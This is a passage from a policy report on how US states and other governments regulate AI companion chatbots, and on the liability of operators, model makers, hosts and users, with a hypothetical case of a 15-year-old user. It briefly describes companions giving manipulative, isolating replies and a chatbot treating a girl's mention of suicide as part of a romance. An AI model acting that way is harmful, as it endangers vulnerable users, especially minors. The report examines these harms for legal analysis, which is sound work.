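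New York's first law took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, according to the statute as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2026). They must also tell every user, adult or child, that the user is not talking to a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

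Both states passed stricter laws in 2026. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections designed for children. An operator that identifies and excludes minors need only meet the age requirement and publish how it does so. An adults-only service running an uncensored model could therefore comply fairly easily.

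Services that admit children must also assess risks before releasing a chatbot, turn off persistent memory and notifications by default, and undergo independent audits. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* adds that these services can be liable for failing to take reasonable measures against romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and manipulative replies that isolate children from friends and family. This covers replies like Replika's "You don't need anyone else."

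*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong describe a narrower duty, which applies when the threat is credible and imminent. The operator can meet it by notifying a linked parent or by giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bans twelve "unsafe" features for minors. One is any output suggesting that the AI is a fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions. Taken literally, this bans most roleplay, including playing an innkeeper in a fantasy game. The list also includes flattery, emotional appeals, encouragement of secrecy and descriptions of sexual conduct, so it covers the written sex scenes that SB 243 leaves out.

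One of the bans could make a companion less safe. It prohibits the chatbot from using personal or health information learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If a girl mentioned self-harm on Monday night, the ban, read literally, would prevent the companion from considering that on Tuesday evening.

Under New York's new rules, a service may offer the features banned for minors only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. A service therefore can't avoid the rules by not knowing its users' ages, and an adult who refuses the check loses access to the characters too.

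| Law | In force | Main requirements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Suicide protocol; notice that the chatbot is AI | Injured people can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York, first law | 5 November 2025 | Suicide protocol; regular notices to all users | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California, Adam's Law | 1 January 2027; most duties from 1 July | Determine ages or protect everyone; risk assessments and audits for services that admit children | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their families |
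| New York, second law | 1 January 2027 | No banned features without an age check | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |

### Other governments and regulators

The US Congress has moved more slowly than the states. The House of Representatives passed a package of child safety bills on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, some covering chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, proposed banning AI companions for minors.

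In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement. The orders were for a study and were not accusations of lawbreaking. Small permissive services such as Chub AI did not receive them.

Australia regulates companion services more directly. Since March 2026, its industry codes on age-restricted material have required services that can produce sexual or self-harm material to keep children away from it, including by checking ages. If a service breaks a code, eSafety can direct it to comply, and ignoring the direction can cost a company up to A$49.5 million. Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia suggests that a regulator can push a small foreign service out of a market without fining it, although adults there also lose access.

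Italy acted against Replika under data protection law. In February 2023 its data authority ordered the app's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the lack of age checks and the risks to children. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025. The authority didn't have to prove that a conversation had injured anyone, which is the hardest thing to prove in the American lawsuits.

Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines, pornography and services where users encounter material from other users. A site for sharing character cards fits the last category better than a private chat with one bot does. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The rules would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent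 before minors use emotional companions, and a human to take over the conversation if a user threatens suicide.

### The model's maker

Someone injured by a product can sometimes sue the maker of one of its parts. Under the usual American rule, the part must itself have been defective, or its maker must have taken a substantial role in building it into the product. A company that only publishes the weights of a general-purpose model has a good defence, since it didn't design the companion. If someone else removed the model's refusals, the company can also argue that the model was no longer the one it released. A company that tunes a model for one service's characters would be in a weaker position. The *Garcia* case might have tested some of these arguments, but it settled.

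The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm. They exempt free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away a model would probably be exempt, but a company that builds the same model into a paid service would not.

The first draft of New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have let injured users sue anyone who "directly or indirectly" created the chatbot. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm and the user then harmed themselves, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the defendant showed otherwise. The draft would also have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" when talking to minors. The signed version dropped all three provisions. It places the duty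 on operators, who provide the chatbot to users, although LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* describes it as a restriction on developers.

Free-speech law might also protect makers. American appeals courts held in 1999 and 2000 that computer source code can be protected expression, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Model weights are a harder case, since they are billions of numbers that nobody writes or reads as a message. If courts protected weights too, a ban on publishing uncensored models would be much harder to defend than a rule requiring a business to check its customers' ages.

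A model's maker can use a licence to restrict what people do with the model. Meta's Llama licence, for example, incorporates a list of forbidden uses and lets Meta terminate the licence of anyone who engages in them. Mistral released the model behind Venice's edition of Dolphin under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with no such list. Mistral therefore has no licence term to enforce against somebody who removes the model's refusals or builds an erotic chatbot with it.

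Even a strict licence has limited force. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. But the law is unsettled on whether copyright covers model weights, because an automated process produces them. Normally only the model's maker could bring such a claim, not an injured user's family, and the maker would first have to find whoever broke the licence. Licences are more useful against established companies, which have reputations and assets to protect.

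### The host that distributes copies

Section 230, an American law from 1996, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A model file uploaded by a hobbyist seems to count as such information, so Hugging Face, as the host, would have a fairly strong defence against a lawsuit over it. A companion service is in a weaker position because its own software generates the replies. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that text generated by AI might fall outside the law's protection, though his remark has no legal force.

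Roleplay mixes content written by users with content generated by the service's model. Suppose a user writes a character card for a cruel stepfather, and the service's model then generates a reply encouraging another user to hurt herself. The service could claim immunity for displaying the card, but would find it harder to do so for the reply. The immunity also doesn't cover federal crimes.

Australia regulates sites that distribute AI models, under standards on the most serious illegal material that have been in force since December 2024. In November 2025 eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns about misuse. The terms now require people who upload models to take steps to reduce the risk that others will use them to make child abuse or pro-terror material. The change doesn't address emotional dependence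 or clinginess, which an uploader could hardly prevent.

Removing a page has a limited effect because users can still use any of the repackaged copies described earlier that a regulator has missed.

### The user, and fictional text about minors

No country discussed here allows people to keep sexual photographs of real children. The law on invented characters varies much more.

| | Drawing or cartoon | Written story |
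|---|---|---|
| United States | Can be a crime if obscene | Can be a crime to send, sell or receive if obscene |
| Britain | A crime to possess if pornographic and grossly offensive | Can be a crime to publish if obscene; possession usually is not |
| Australia | Can be a crime to possess | Can be a crime to possess |

The US federal definition of child pornography covers only visual material. The Supreme Court struck down part of an earlier definition in 2002, partly because computer-generated images can be produced without abusing any child. The same reasoning applies to stories. But a story can still be illegal if it is obscene, meaning that it appeals to a shameful interest in sex, describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

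Text has led to convictions. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld a conviction that rested partly on emails describing sexual acts with children. However, the Supreme Court held in 1969 that people may privately possess obscene material at home. Together, the rulings suggest that where the model runs could matter, because a hosted service sends text to the user over the internet, as with Whorley's emails, while a model running on the user's laptop does not.

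Britain bans possession of many pornographic drawings of children but has no equivalent offence for stories. Written advice on how to abuse a child is a separate crime. The Obscene Publications Act also covers publishing text, and in 2012 the Court of Appeal held that an online chat with one other person could count as publication. It is less clear whether typing to a model would count, since no other person might ever read the conversation.

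Australia's federal definition of child abuse material includes material that describes, in a sexual context, a person who is or is implied to be under 18, if reasonable people would find it offensive. The person doesn't have to exist. Keeping a roleplay that a British user could lawfully have on a computer might therefore be a serious offence in Australia.

### One service with a 15-year-old customer

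Suppose an anonymous hobbyist removes the refusals from an open-weight model and posts it on a site hosted abroad. Two people in Texas use the model to run a website where 500 customers pay $10 a month to talk to romantic characters. A 15-year-old in New York signs up, claims to be 22 and talks to a character every night for three months. When she mentions suicide, the character treats it as part of the romance.

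If this happened in 2026, New York's first law would apply even though the owners live in Texas. It would require them to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, but not to check her age. Without the protocol, they could face penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or $1.35 million over the three months. The business takes in $5,000 a month, so the attorney general could easily close it but would have trouble collecting the money.

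From January 2027, the girl's false age would no longer protect the owners in New York. Until the state adopts more detailed rules, a service can accept a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor. In California, a false age could still protect the owners from SB 243's duties towards known minors until most of Adam's Law takes effect in July.

Her family could also sue the owners for negligence or for selling a defective product, as Garcia did. Suing anyone else would be difficult. The family would need the hobbyist's name, and the foreign host might ignore an American court's demand for it. The company that made the original model could point out that it had released the model with refusals. The company could revoke the service's licence if the terms allowed, but this would not compensate the family.

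If the website closed, the girl could download the same model and a free chat program. Nobody would then be running the companion for her, so there would be no service for the companion laws to regulate. A court might ask whether the program's developer counts as an operator, but New York's law is aimed at people who provide the AI companion, and the developer may have supplied only a chat interface with no companion in it.

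### Objections and replies

New York's new law may conflict with free speech protections. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech. A teenager's fantasy roleplay in which an AI-played innkeeper says he is homesick seems similar to such a game, but the New York law would forbid it. Defenders can argue that the law targets a simulated relationship rather than an idea, and that a video game sold in a shop doesn't store what a child says about her troubles or generate messages urging her to stay. That argument supports restricting companions more strongly than restricting fantasy games, but the law makes little distinction between them.

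In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That decision helps states defend age checks for sexual roleplay, but it may not justify them for flattery or friendly conversation. A separate proposal in Congress, the CHATBOT Act, has drawn an objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) argues that the Act would restrict families' freedom.

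Age checks also worry adults who don't want a company to link their passport to their sexual fantasies, especially after leaks like the one at Muah.ai. New York requires services to offer a method that either doesn't use government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the service. Services must also delete the age data immediately, though this doesn't protect the chats. In California, phones and app stores will send an app only the user's age bracket. But Eichen and Leong note that this signal may be unavailable in a web browser, where services may have to use facial analysis or identity documents instead.

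Small developers object that compliance costs fall hardest on them. Ambrose warns that differing state laws could be complicated to follow and still fail to protect children. Suppose compliance costs any service $60,000 a year. The Texas website would spend $10 a month per customer, which is all its revenue, while a service with five million customers would spend a tenth of a cent. Real costs would rise somewhat with size, but a small service would still pay more per customer.

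An exemption for small companies would cover some of the services with the fewest safeguards. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff when eSafety questioned them, and having few employees doesn't make a company's service safer for children. California's lighter rules for adults-only services are a more sensible concession because they reduce a small company's work without excusing it from finding out whether its users are children.

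Larger businesses have objected to how many products the laws cover. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would cover homework tools, coding assistants and research software. The final law exempts research and technical tools only if they can't respond on other subjects, so a general assistant is still covered. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, defended regulation by pointing to Adam Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

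Raine's case supports the broad definition because he used ChatGPT, not an app sold as a companion. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state laws to exempt some of their main products. A law limited to apps marketed as companions would not cover general assistants, even though many people on the AI-partner forum described earlier formed their relationships with one.
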